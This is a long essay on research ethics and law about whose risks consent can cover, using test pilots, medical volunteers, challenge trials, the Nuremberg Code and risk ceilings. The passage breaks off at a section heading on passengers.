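# Consent and risk: dangerous experiments on volunteers compared with risks that new technology imposes on everyone

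## What consent is and which risks it can cover

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they experiment on a volunteer. It also matters in dangerous jobs such as test flying, where people accept risks to their lives that nobody could rightly force on them. But new machines, drugs and industries can also hurt people who never volunteered, which raises the practical question of whose risks one person's consent can cover.

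Suppose a prototype aircraft has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. A pilot flies it alone over an empty desert, and then flies it over a town. The pilot then flies another craft that is just as likely to fail, but whose failure would harm everyone on Earth. The pilot is an experienced adult who knows the odds and freely agrees to all three flights.

On the flight over the desert, the pilot's consent does much to justify the risk. A crash would still be a terrible loss, but the maker would have endangered only someone who had accepted the danger. On the flight over the town, the pilot faces the same risk and has still agreed to it, but the people below have not. If a crash would destroy one of 5,000 houses, each equally likely to be hit, a given household's risk is 1 in 500,000, far smaller than the pilot's. On the last flight, everyone alive faces the same 1 in 100 risk as the pilot, who is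 the only one of some eight billion people to have agreed to it.

Risk is the possibility of harm, and its size depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a founding statement of American research ethics, a national commission remarked that talk of "small" or "high" risk often blurs the two (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). A risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of harm without that person's consent. The desert flight imposes no risk in this sense, while the town flight imposes one on every household below. The people in those houses are bystanders, whom the flight may harm although they are neither its subjects nor its operators. If they heard about the test, they could drive away for the afternoon. The last flight allows no such escape because it creates a population-wide risk, one that falls on everyone in a society,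 or on everyone alive, and that no individual can avoid by refusing.

### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Philosophers use the word "claim" for a right that one person holds against another. The pilot has a claim that the aircraft maker not endanger the pilot's life, and consenting waives that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, person A consents to B's doing something to A under a certain description of what B will do. Each part of this formula limits the permission. A man who lets his physician touch his testicles to check for cancer has not permitted the same touch from a stranger, or from the physician for another purpose. A pilot who agrees to fly the prototype as briefed has not agreed to fly it with a cracked wing spar that the engineers did not disclose.

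The formula also uses A for both the person who consents and the person whom the act affects. This is why the pilot's agreement does so little to justify the risk to the town. Each resident has their own claim against being harmed, and the pilot cannot waive it for them, just as nobody can forgive money that a stranger owes to a neighbour.

The result does not seem to depend on any one theory of why consent matters. Some writers value consent as protection, because they think people usually judge their own good better than an expert does and care about it more. Others appeal to autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own life, or to the idea that people own their bodies. These accounts disagree about many cases, but all of them seem to imply that the pilot cannot consent for a family in the town, because the pilot is no judge of what is good for the family, does not control their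 lives and does not own their bodies.

Parents can consent to treatment for their children, and relatives can consent for a patient in a coma. In both cases the proxy exercises the other person's claim and must act in that person's interests. The Belmont commission wanted proxies who would understand the patient's situation, act in the patient's best interest and watch the research closely enough to withdraw the patient if needed. The test pilot is not a proxy for the town. Whether a vote or an elected government can stand in for each resident's consent is a separate question.

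People easily mistake other things, such as wanting, for consent. Suppose a surgeon, while removing an appendix, also takes off a mole that the sleeping patient had privately hoped to lose. The patient is pleased but had not consented to the mole's removal, because consent in medicine requires some outward expression, even if only holding out an arm for a needle. People also consent to things they do not want at all, as when earthquake survivors agree to an amputation in order to live.

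Expecting a harm is also different from consenting to it. The legal scholar Jodi Gardner observes in *Rethinking Risk-Taking* (2023) that people cross roads knowing that some drivers are negligent, and that nobody can reasonably read this as giving up the right to sue. Putting up with a danger is not consent either. A family may stay under a flight path for twenty years because it cannot afford to move. Even a benefit to the person does not replace consent. A transfusion might save the life of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on religious grounds, but most ethicists and courts would still forbid doctors to force it on a competent adult. Likewise, the townspeople's future benefit from safer aircraft does not show that they agreed to the test.

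Silence can express consent where people share a convention that gives it that meaning, as when a patient watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not object. When a patient is unconscious in an emergency, doctors sometimes speak of "presumed" consent. Critics call this a fiction, and they are right if it means that the patient has actually agreed. It makes more sense as a guess that the patient would agree if able to. A town's failure to protest against a test flight does not count as consent, because no convention gives it that meaning. This is especially clear when the residents have not heard of the flight.

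### What makes consent valid

Consent waives a claim only if it is valid. Informed consent, the standard in medicine and research, is permission from a person who is capable of deciding, knows and understands what someone proposes to do, and is free to refuse. Research ethics also requires that the person be free to withdraw later. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met.

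Consent requires capacity. A twelve-year-old who asks to join a drug trial may hear a full explanation, repeat the risks correctly and be under no pressure, but still lacks the maturity and legal standing to make such a serious decision alone, so the researchers must ask a parent for permission. Refusing requires much less capacity. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to respect objections even from people who cannot consent, unless the study offers a treatment they could not get elsewhere.

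Disclosure fails if the investigator leaves out that an earlier volunteer's heart stopped, even if the volunteer is an adult who understands the whole briefing. How much an investigator must disclose is disputed. Courts have variously asked what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient would find relevant. The Belmont commission thought custom a poor guide in research, because research happens where no common understanding exists yet. It suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who takes on danger without needing to and may therefore want to know more than a patient would.

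The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists generally accept that people can give informed consent even when side effects are unknown, provided the only reason is that the science is young. US research regulations provide for a warning, where appropriate, that a procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee. This matters for prototypes, because their makers seldom have a precise figure for the risk, such as 1 in 100. A pilot can validly accept an uncertain danger, but the makers have to tell the pilot that it is uncertain.

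Volunteers can misunderstand an experiment even when everything has been disclosed to them. A cancer patient may be told plainly that chance will decide whether she gets the new drug or a placebo, yet still believe that her doctor will pick whichever suits her best. Researchers call this common mistake the therapeutic misconception. Some philosophers hold that such a patient has not authorised anything. Others reply that her consent is valid if the investigators gave her a fair and honest chance to understand, since they have then neither deceived nor exploited her. The stricter view is more persuasive where the stakes are high. Under the Belmont Report, investigators' duty to check comprehension grows with the seriousness of the risk, and they might sometimes give volunteers a test.

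Even a well-informed patient does not consent voluntarily if her doctor tells her that her ordinary care will stop unless she enrols. This is coercion, an overt threat of harm made to get compliance. The commission distinguished it from undue influence, which works through an excessive or improper reward, and admitted that it could not say precisely where acceptable persuasion ends. Prisoners troubled the commission most, because barring them from volunteering denies them a choice that others have, but prison can pressure people into studies they would refuse outside.

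Some writers also doubt the consent of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, because they think a person with no decent alternative cannot choose freely. But that argument would also invalidate the consent of a rich patient whose only alternative to a very unpleasant drug is death, and nobody thinks doctors should therefore withhold the drug. A better test of whether consent is valid seems to be whether the person making the offer has unfairly reduced the other's options. A robber who demands money at gunpoint has done so, while a researcher who offers a trial has added an option. Desperation may still make the poor man's choice less free, and researchers have a stronger case for inviting him if they can give him the drug whether or not he enrols.

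A volunteer who has given valid consent can also withdraw it at any time without penalty, whereas someone who has sold a car cannot take the sale back. Once the volunteer withdraws, the signed form no longer justifies continuing the experiment or keeping them on the ward. Withdrawing gives the volunteer control over what other people do next, but it may not end the risk. Someone who has swallowed a drug may still be harmed by it after leaving the study, and a pilot who quits at 10,000 metres still has to descend.

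### Where the research rules come from

The best-known statement of these rules is the Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in August 1947 as part of their verdict on Karl Brandt and 22 others. The defendants, mostly physicians, were charged with crimes that included experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Several argued that no law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. The judges answered with ten points, which open with the sentence "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Germany had issued guidelines forbidding non-therapeutic experiments without consent before Hitler took power, but they did not protect the prisoners. The Code's fifth point also limits the danger to which researchers may expose even a willing subject.

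Doctors in other countries paid the Code little attention for about twenty years. In 1964 the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, which relaxed the Code's consent rule by letting a guardian consent for someone unable to. The Declaration's first major revision, in 1975, introduced review by independent committees and, according to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, put more weight on informed consent. The latest revision dates from October 2024. The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), which contains the drafting group's proposals for that text, replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout as a mark of respect.

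The US Congress set up the Belmont commission in 1974. The commission's report cites several abuses, including the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor rural Black men to avoid interrupting their observations. The commission based the duty to obtain consent on the principle of respect for persons. Its other two principles were beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. The Common Rule, the regulation that governs most federally supported research on people, puts those principles into legal form.

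The Common Rule also shows the limits of this tradition. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information, either by intervening or interacting with that person or by using identifiable private data or samples. The consent rules therefore leave out bystanders who may face a real risk but supply no data, such as a household under the flight path that nobody is studying. The Belmont commission expressly declined to set policy on social experimentation and left it to a successor.

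Even for research subjects, a review board may waive consent if, among other conditions, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver and carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. When volunteers do consent, they accept the hazards of the experiment, but the consent form may not release the researchers from liability for negligence.

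### Volenti non fit injuria

Outside medicine, judges have long used the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. It is the legal form of voluntary assumption of risk, the knowing and free acceptance of a danger, which weakens or removes a later complaint about the harm. If the defence succeeds, the injured person gets no compensation. According to CLIC's *Voluntary assumption of risk (volenti non fit injuria)*, a public guide to Hong Kong law, the defendant must prove that the claimant agreed to free the defendant from legal responsibility, did so voluntarily, and knew the full nature and extent of the risk, not just that there was some danger.

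Gardner separates this defence from consent in the strict sense. A patient who consents to an incision agrees to a definite event, whereas a person who assumes a risk agrees only to the chance of one. In *Morris v Murray*, reported in 1991, the English Court of Appeal held that a man who went flying with a drunken pilot had accepted the risk of the pilot's negligence. Gardner points out that the man would hardly have given the pilot permission to injure him by crashing, if asked. The sober test pilot over the desert likewise agreed only to a 1 in 100 chance of death. His agreement is still a real waiver, but its worth depends on whether he had accurate information about the risk.

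Courts and legislators have limited the defence. E-Law Resources' *Volenti non fit injuria* summarises an 1891 case in which the House of Lords recognised that an employee who complains of an unsafe practice but keeps working has not truly agreed to give up any legal rights. Judges also do not treat rescuers as having freely accepted the danger they face. British statutes bar the defence against passengers injured on public roads and invalidate contract terms that exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Since 1945 judges have been able to reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault, so they have less reason to refuse compensation altogether. By Gardner's figures, road accidents account for 79 per cent of successful injury claims and work for another 7.5 per cent, which leaves few claims to which the defence could apply.

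Gardner would abolish it because people with less money and power accept more dangers, having fewer ways to avoid them. A judge made a similar point in 1888, saying of a workman that "his poverty, not his will" took the risk. The argument is strong for the labourer but weaker for people who had every chance to decline. In a case about two workers who defied a safety order, Lord Reid saw "a world of difference" between being careless together and deliberately disobeying in full knowledge of the risk.

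The outcome of that debate makes no difference to the people in the town. However broadly a judge applies the maxim, the defendant must show that the particular claimant accepted the particular danger. A resident asleep under the flight path has not done so, and the pilot's signed consent is no defence to the resident's claim if wreckage hits the house.

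## How much danger a willing research volunteer may accept

Most people would let the pilot over the desert make a flight with a 1 in 100 chance of death, but many would hesitate over a medical experiment that was likely to kill half its volunteers. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) imagine a study in which ten competent adults each face a 50 per cent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is five, which is the number of people exposed multiplied by each person's chance of death. The study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, that benefit could outweigh the deaths. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be wrong, however freely the volunteers agreed.

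Few research laws set a limit on the risk a consenting adult may accept. The US Common Rule requires researchers to avoid unnecessary risks and to keep the rest reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but it sets no maximum for consenting adults. Review committees still reject some studies as too dangerous, and some international guidance supports them. Under the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, neither great scientific value nor valid consent can justify certain risks, according to *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026).

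The dispute is about net risk, which is the risk to a volunteer that is not offset by a possible medical benefit to them. A dying patient who tries a toxic drug may face a high risk but little net risk, whereas all of a healthy volunteer's risk is net risk.

### Arguments for a ceiling

The bioethicist David Resnik has proposed that no healthy volunteer should face more than a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, such as death or permanent disability, though he would allow slightly more risk in research on a compelling public health problem. It is hard to see why the limit should be 1 per cent. As Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues point out, that is close to an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95, but an ordinary car ride carries a risk of at most about 1 in 300,000. A limit based on a lifetime of driving is therefore more than three thousand times higher than one based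 on a single ride. Drivers get a lifetime of travel in return for their risk, while a healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit. This weakens the lifetime comparison, even though most people would join a dangerous trial only once.

The philosopher Alex John London instead argues that volunteers should face no more net risk than people do in other activities that society approves of, that aim to help others and that the public oversees. Miller and Joffe (2009), in *Limits to research risks*, doubt that this comparison can settle the matter, because a society may tolerate a risk it ought to forbid. They still find it useful, and think the closest match is living organ donation, in which a surgeon also endangers one healthy person to help another.

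Suppose scientists wanted to remove kidneys from healthy volunteers, study how to preserve the organs outside the body, and then discard them. The surgery would be as safe as in ordinary donation, and the knowledge might eventually save many lives. Miller and Joffe expect that ethics committees would hesitate to approve the study, mainly because a transplant very probably helps its recipient, while any single study may produce nothing useful. They conclude that researchers should be reluctant to expose volunteers to a substantial chance of serious harm. But they reject any limit fixed in advance, because a vaccine study in a deadly influenza epidemic might justify far more risk than routine research.

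Miller and Joffe add that deaths in research damage the public trust on which it depends. Segal and Wendler reply that a limit on risk based on trust would make a lethal trial acceptable if researchers ran it in private, or while a war distracted the public.

Segal and Wendler think the limit comes from consent itself, which cannot make every act permissible. A person's consent does not make it permissible for someone else to enslave them, or to put a revolver with one loaded chamber to their head and pull the trigger. One explanation is that people have the power to consent because it serves their interests. Extending it to such acts would expose them to disastrous mistakes and almost never help them. Another explanation is that respecting people means taking seriously both their choices and their basic interests, including their interest in staying alive. On either view, consent can cover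 a research kidney biopsy, with an estimated risk of death between about 1 in 8,000 and 3 in 1,000, but not a 50 per cent chance of death.

The limit applies to levels of risk, so it does not invalidate every bad bargain or sacrifice, but it ignores the purpose of the risk. Suppose ten doctors offered to face a 50 per cent chance of death in a trial that would almost certainly end a pandemic killing millions. If their consent had no force, enrolling them would be as wrong as forcing ten captives to take part, which is hard to believe. The study imagined earlier combines an enormous risk with a remote and slight benefit to each patient, so it does not show that the size of the risk alone makes the study wrong.

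### Soldiers, rescuers and kidney donors

Opponents of a ceiling on risk appeal to autonomy. Adults may smoke, climb mountains and join the army, and John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good never justifies coercing them. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues report the bioethicist Robert Steel's argument that researchers can treat participants acceptably even in a study with a very unfavourable risk profile, provided that the study's goals and its way of selecting participants are sensitive enough to their values. The autonomy argument may go further than many of its supporters want, because a committee that rejects a study whose benefits are too small for its risks also decides on the volunteers' behalf. A consistent libertarian would therefore abolish that test as well.

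However, a climber takes the risk herself, while a research volunteer needs someone else to impose it. A ceiling on risk restricts what researchers may do to other people, and a right to risk one's own life does not obviously include a right to a scientist's help. This weakens the comparison with mountaineers and smokers. It weakens the comparison with kidney donors less, because they also need someone else to operate on them.

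Segal and Wendler put the risk of death from donating a kidney at 3 to 6 in 10,000. *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors* (Massie and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3 in 10,000 American donors died within 90 days of surgery in the decade to 2002, and 0.9 in 10,000 in the decade to 2022. A research ceiling tied to kidney donation would therefore have fallen by more than two-thirds because transplant surgery became safer, with no change in research or its volunteers.

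The figures for other dangerous occupations are harder to use. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite about 38 deaths a year per 100,000 military personnel, which is close to the older estimates for kidney donation. Their figure for firefighters, 3.4 deaths per 100,000 fires, is not an individual firefighter's risk of dying, because several firefighters may attend one fire and each attends many in a career. These risks are all far below 1 per cent, so they do little to support the case for letting a volunteer accept much more.

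Organ donation also has limits. Doctors turn away some willing donors for the donors' own good, which *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy* treats as a form of paternalism that needs justification, and a healthy person may not give away both kidneys. People's approval also depends on who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* observes that almost no one objects to a transplant for a sick sibling, but that concern grows when the recipient is a stranger, and grows further as the link between the risk and the benefit becomes less direct.

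One compromise is to require a higher ratio of benefit to harm as the risk rises. In a formula that Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues take from Williams and colleagues, a low-risk study needs only as much expected benefit to the population as expected harm to volunteers, and a medium-risk study needs 100 times as much. When the risk is 1 per cent or above, the required ratio is 1,000x² to 1, where x is the risk in per cent. A trial that exposed 100 people to a 1 per cent risk of death would have one expected death, so it would need to save 1,000 lives. At 10 per cent, with ten expected deaths, it would need to save a million. The numbers are arbitrary, and Williams and colleagues offer them as a starting point for discussion. But the formula explains why almost every very dangerous study is wrong without supposing that consent stops being valid at some level of risk.

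### Researchers who share the danger

The fifth point of the Nuremberg Code, often called Article 5, forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects". Miller and Joffe note that this does not specify how likely death must be for an experiment to be forbidden, or whether the value of the knowledge matters. They trace the exception to the yellow fever experiments that the US Army doctor Walter Reed led in Cuba around 1900.

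At the time, yellow fever killed between 10 and 60 per cent of its victims, and doctors could offer only supportive care. Reed's team exposed volunteers to mosquitoes they suspected of carrying the disease, and injected some volunteers with patients' blood. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill. Jesse Lazear, a physician on the team, let an infected mosquito bite his colleague James Carroll, who nearly died. Some weeks later, in September 1900, Lazear died, apparently after infecting himself.

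Lazear had permission to let the mosquito bite Carroll because Carroll knew what it might carry and agreed. If Lazear had let the same mosquito bite a sleeping orderly, his willingness to be bitten himself would not have excused him, because a researcher, like the test pilot, can waive only their own claim not to be endangered. Similarly, a drunk driver shares the danger with his passengers and everyone else on the road, but nobody thinks this entitles him to drive.

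Barry Marshall's experiment needed no such permission. In 1984 the Australian doctor drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium he suspected of causing stomach disease, and his stomach was inflamed within about ten days. He endangered only himself, apart from some chance of passing the infection to his family. His case supports a freedom to experiment on oneself, but Article 5 concerns physicians who experiment on other people as well as on themselves.

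A researcher who goes first can still give good evidence that she believes her own safety estimate, and she has a strong reason to check it. But she can be sincere and wrong. In 1892 the German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank cholera bacteria because he wrongly doubted that they could cause the disease by themselves, and he became only mildly ill. If he had then asked his students to drink them, his example would have reassured them even though his belief was mistaken. A researcher may also be healthier than the volunteers, and usually gains more from success. So the exception is best read as a safeguard that a dangerous experiment might need in addition to each volunteer's consent and a good reason for the risk.

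The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a different reason for researchers to be the first volunteers. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), he argued that medical progress is usually an optional goal. Dying of a disease that has no cure yet is a misfortune, but society has not wronged those who die by failing to progress faster, so it cannot demand that others risk their lives for a cure. Even a volunteer who signs a form may be used as mere material for someone else's purpose. Jonas thought the experiment is redeemed when the volunteer understands its purpose and makes it their own.

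Jonas argued that scientists should recruit themselves and their colleagues first, then other people with the knowledge, motivation and freedom to make a real choice, and last the poor, the ignorant and the captive, who are the easiest to recruit. He accepted that this would slow research down. It also has other drawbacks. Researchers may learn little from a trial on scientists about how a drug affects anyone else, and junior staff may find it hard to refuse the head of their laboratory. His ordering is most useful for experiments that need only a few healthy people, because researchers can then be selective about whose consent they accept.

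### The case for infecting volunteers with COVID-19

In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, often to test a vaccine. Nord‐Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 such trials between 1980 and 2021, in which more than 15,000 participants had 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. That record is still statistically compatible with an average risk of death as high as 1 in 5,000. Researchers have also mostly chosen diseases that are mild or curable, and *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* warns that some later complications may have gone unpublished.

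In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed challenge trials for COVID-19, which was then neither reliably mild nor curable, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020). They began their argument with the size of the emergency, citing one model that suggested 20 million people might die that year even if countries slowed the virus and shielded the elderly.

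Their next premise is that a challenge trial would bring a vaccine sooner. A conventional phase 3 trial, the large field test before approval, gives thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and waits for enough of them to catch the disease. A challenge trial would deliberately expose all its participants and might need only about 100 people. A separate study would give the vaccine to at least 3,000 others to check its short-term safety. Eyal and colleagues thought this approach could save several months and so prevent thousands or even millions of deaths.

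They then argue that volunteers can authorise the risk, noting that society already asks people to fight fires, give organs and test the toxicity of drugs. Investigators would recruit only adults aged 20 to 45 and test their comprehension several times. They would isolate the volunteers until they were no longer infectious, so that the trial endangered nobody else.

The last premise is that the net risk would be low. Volunteers would be young and healthy, the vaccine might protect some of them, and all would get close monitoring and the best available care, perhaps including new drugs. They would also come from places where the virus was spreading fast, so many would probably have caught it anyway. Eyal and colleagues argued that the trial's risk would fall below a reasonable limit, so they did not need to reject all limits on risk.

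The weakest part of this premise is its appeal to infections that would have happened anyway. People are often at high risk of infection because they live in crowded homes or cannot stay away from work. If a trial recruits them, its added risk looks small only because their ordinary lives are dangerous. The reasoning also fails for anyone who could soon get a vaccine that someone else has already tested.

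Critics raised other problems. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* pointed out that doctors can rescue volunteers in typhoid trials with antibiotics, but had no such treatment for the new virus. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, objected that the trials' social value depends on both the possibility of faster vaccines and some expectation that governments and companies will develop and distribute them.

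### What the trials found

Researchers led by Imperial College London began the first COVID-19 challenge study in March 2021, when Britain was already vaccinating its population. The study therefore came too late to speed up the first vaccines. The researchers aimed to find a safe infectious dose and learn how infection develops, so that researchers could use the method later.

The investigators enrolled 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had never had COVID-19 or been vaccinated against it. They put a small dose of the original strain into each volunteer's nose and kept everyone in quarantine for at least 14 days afterwards. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team later excluded two people who had caught the virus before the experiment began. Of the other 34, 18 developed a sustained infection.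 One had no symptoms, the rest had a mild illness, and nobody needed hospital treatment or extra oxygen. Nearly all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell, but it had returned or greatly improved within six months (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*).

None of the 36 people died, but that is weak evidence about the risk they took. Even if each had faced a 1 in 100 chance of death, there was about a 70 per cent chance that all would survive. The best evidence came from natural infections, which the campaign group 1Day Sooner used in 2021 to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

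The study also found a possible cognitive harm. Trender and colleagues gave the volunteers 11 computer tasks before exposure to the virus, during quarantine and for a year afterwards. Relative to their own earlier scores, the infected volunteers did worse than the uninfected ones throughout, with the largest differences in memory and planning. The gap during the follow-up year averaged about 0.4 standard deviations of scores in the general population. None of the volunteers reported lasting cognitive symptoms, and the practical importance of the difference is unclear. The comparison is also small, and infection was not randomly assigned, since everyone received the virus and some resisted it. If the effect is real, the volunteers' consent covers it only if the investigators had told them that the long-term effects were unknown.

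The trial showed when rapid tests detect the virus, which influenced British policy on how often people should test. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a second study, in Oxford, in which researchers gave the same strain to 36 volunteers who had already had COVID-19. They raised the dose ten-thousandfold but produced no sustained infections, and saw no serious adverse events. Fourteen of the volunteers later caught the Omicron variant in ordinary life. Immunity and new variants had made the method outdated before researchers could use it to test vaccines in people like these volunteers. By mid-2025 researchers in Singapore were running a trial with the newer Delta variant.

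Dengue trials support one part of Eyal and colleagues' argument, their prediction that a challenge trial could expose a harmful vaccine after very few people had received it. Kalimuddin and colleagues describe an American study in which volunteers who had received an experimental dengue vaccine became sicker after infection than unvaccinated volunteers. A field trial might have given that vaccine to thousands of people before anyone noticed the harm.

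Predictions of volunteers' risk have been less reliable. Investigators in Thailand chose a weakened dengue strain that they expected to cause only a rash and virus in the blood. Four of their first five volunteers developed symptomatic dengue, perhaps because earlier infections with related viruses had primed their immune systems. In Bangladesh, 192 volunteers received the same strain and generally had mild symptoms. Regulators at the 2025 symposium welcomed such results as supporting evidence but said that challenge trials could not yet replace large field trials for dengue. Investigators can therefore promise less benefit in return for the risk, because much of the original case for challenge trials depended on skipping the field trial.

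### What volunteers understand

The case for letting people accept high risks assumes that they know what they are accepting. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants and found that understanding had not improved in thirty years. About 76 per cent understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55 per cent could name at least one risk, 53 per cent understood what a placebo was, and 52 per cent understood that chance would decide their treatment. About 62 per cent were free of the therapeutic misconception, which is the mistaking of research for care tailored to the individual patient.

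Some of these people may have understood the facts when they signed and forgotten them by the interview. Many were also patients hoping for a cure, whereas healthy volunteers have less reason to mistake an experiment for treatment. The results are still worrying for dangerous research, because people who understand a high risk tend not to volunteer. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a trial with a 10 per cent chance of death, and half of them wrongly think it is safe. If 1 in 100 of those who understand the risk enrol and 1 in 10 of those who think it is safe do, the trial gets 5 volunteers who understand the danger and 50 who do not.

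A limit on risk would reduce the harm from such mistakes, but it would also exclude the five who understood what they were doing. A comprehension test would admit those five, and the others once they understood. The test is better for small trials, where investigators have time to question each person. It works less well if volunteers have a reason to hide their doubts, as they may when they are paid.

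### Payment for risk

Volunteers in the first British COVID-19 study could receive up to £4,565. The investigators used the national living wage and a standard formula to calculate compensation for time and inconvenience, but not for danger. Reed's team did pay for danger in its yellow fever experiments in Cuba, giving Spanish immigrants who took part 100 dollars in gold and another 100 if they fell ill.

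Różyńska (2022), in *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments*, argues that payment should rise with risk, while noting that ethicists and policymakers have not agreed on this. Employers often pay more for dangerous work, and it seems unfair for a sponsor to profit from volunteers' risk while paying only for their time. Opponents fear that large sums will tempt poor people to ignore the danger or to conceal an illness that would exclude them. Large sums may also lead people to join one trial after another. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* finds drug trials in healthy volunteers relatively safe overall but warns that little is known about the risk that builds up over repeated trials.

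Paying volunteers to take risks is harder to justify if the money distorts their judgement of the risk than if it simply gives them a reason to accept it. Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, offered people different sums to join two real trials and found no evidence that higher payments made them less sensitive to risk. Both trials were fairly safe, so the result may not hold for dangerous ones. But it suggests that cutting payments is a poor way to protect volunteers, who would be paid less to face the same risk.

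### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with drugs and diet. He could expect no lasting benefit from the trial. He joined because he hoped it would help babies born with the fatal form of the disease, not for money. The investigators infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

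US regulators found that the investigators had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form Gelsinger signed did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of similar viruses, and the head of the research institute held shares in a company with an interest in the technology. Gelsinger was an adult whom nobody forced to take part, and he could have validly accepted a danger that science did not yet understand. But the investigators knew things about the danger that he did not, which casts serious doubt on his consent.

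A ceiling might not have saved him, because a committee has to apply it to the investigators' estimate of the risk. Miller and Joffe mention two later disasters in which the investigators' estimate was wrong. Ellen Roche died in an experiment on the causes of asthma, and several healthy men in a British drug trial had severe immune reactions. Neither the investigators nor the committees had expected a high risk, so a 1 per cent ceiling would probably have let both studies go ahead.

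## Test flying: the people aboard and the people below

Jesse Gelsinger relied on his investigators for almost everything he knew about the danger, and he could not escape it once the virus was in his blood. A test pilot is usually better placed. The pilot agrees to the flight, knows the machine, has some control over what happens, and is the main person who will die if it goes wrong. Because these four features usually occur together, it is easy to mistake which of them justifies the risk. At least one is missing in the cases of a pilot under orders, a passenger who cannot steer, a passenger whom the operator has misled, and a spectator on the ground.

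Test flying can be very dangerous for the pilot. By NASA's count, twelve pilots flew the X-15, an American rocket plane, 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One pilot, Michael Adams, died when his aircraft broke up in November 1967. That is about 1 death in 200 flights, or 1 in 12 pilots, who each flew about 17 times on average. A 1 per cent limit on the risk of death would therefore have permitted a single flight but not a typical pilot's full series of flights. Most test pilots flew less dangerous aircraft, so these figures are not an average for the profession.

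### A pilot under orders

Suppose an air force orders a conscript to fly a prototype that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing him. He knows the aircraft as well as its designers do, he holds the controls, and nobody lives below. His skill makes the flight safer, but his knowledge and control do not replace his consent. Without it, his commanders need some other justification for putting him in the cockpit, such as a desperate war.

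Most military test pilots volunteered for the forces and competed for places at a test pilots' school, so they accepted in advance a job in which they would receive dangerous orders. That consent covers much of the risk they take, but it is harder to withdraw than a research volunteer's. A military pilot who refuses to fly on the morning of a test may be punished, and a civilian test pilot may lose their career.

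US rules for commercial spacecraft address part of this problem by requiring disclosure before hiring, when prospective crew members can most easily decline. Under eCFR's *Part 460—Human Space Flight Requirements*, the operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe to carry people.

### A limit that astronauts cannot waive

Astronauts know a great deal about the dangers of their work, and many would accept more danger than NASA allows. In 2022 NASA limited the radiation an astronaut may receive from spaceflight to 600 millisieverts over a career. It based the limit on the dose that would give a 35-year-old woman an average added risk of about 3 per cent of dying of cancer. The previous limit varied with age and sex, so women reached it sooner than men.

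A return trip to Mars with a long stay on the surface would probably exceed the limit, since measurements by the Curiosity rover imply a dose of roughly 1,000 millisieverts. An astronaut cannot authorise the extra dose by signing a form, because only NASA can make an exception. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies advised the agency to develop a transparent procedure for making exceptions.

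A better argument for the limit than paternalism is that it protects astronauts' freedom to refuse a higher risk. NASA has more astronauts than seats, so if individuals could waive the limit, those who declined would lose flights to those who agreed, and soon everyone would be under pressure to agree. This argument applies to an employer that controls access to space, and is much weaker for a private explorer with her own rocket. It also does not show where the limit should be. A 3 per cent risk is three times the ceiling that Resnik proposed for healthy research volunteers, although a cancer that kills decades later takes fewer years of life than a crash.

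### Passengers who cannot steer

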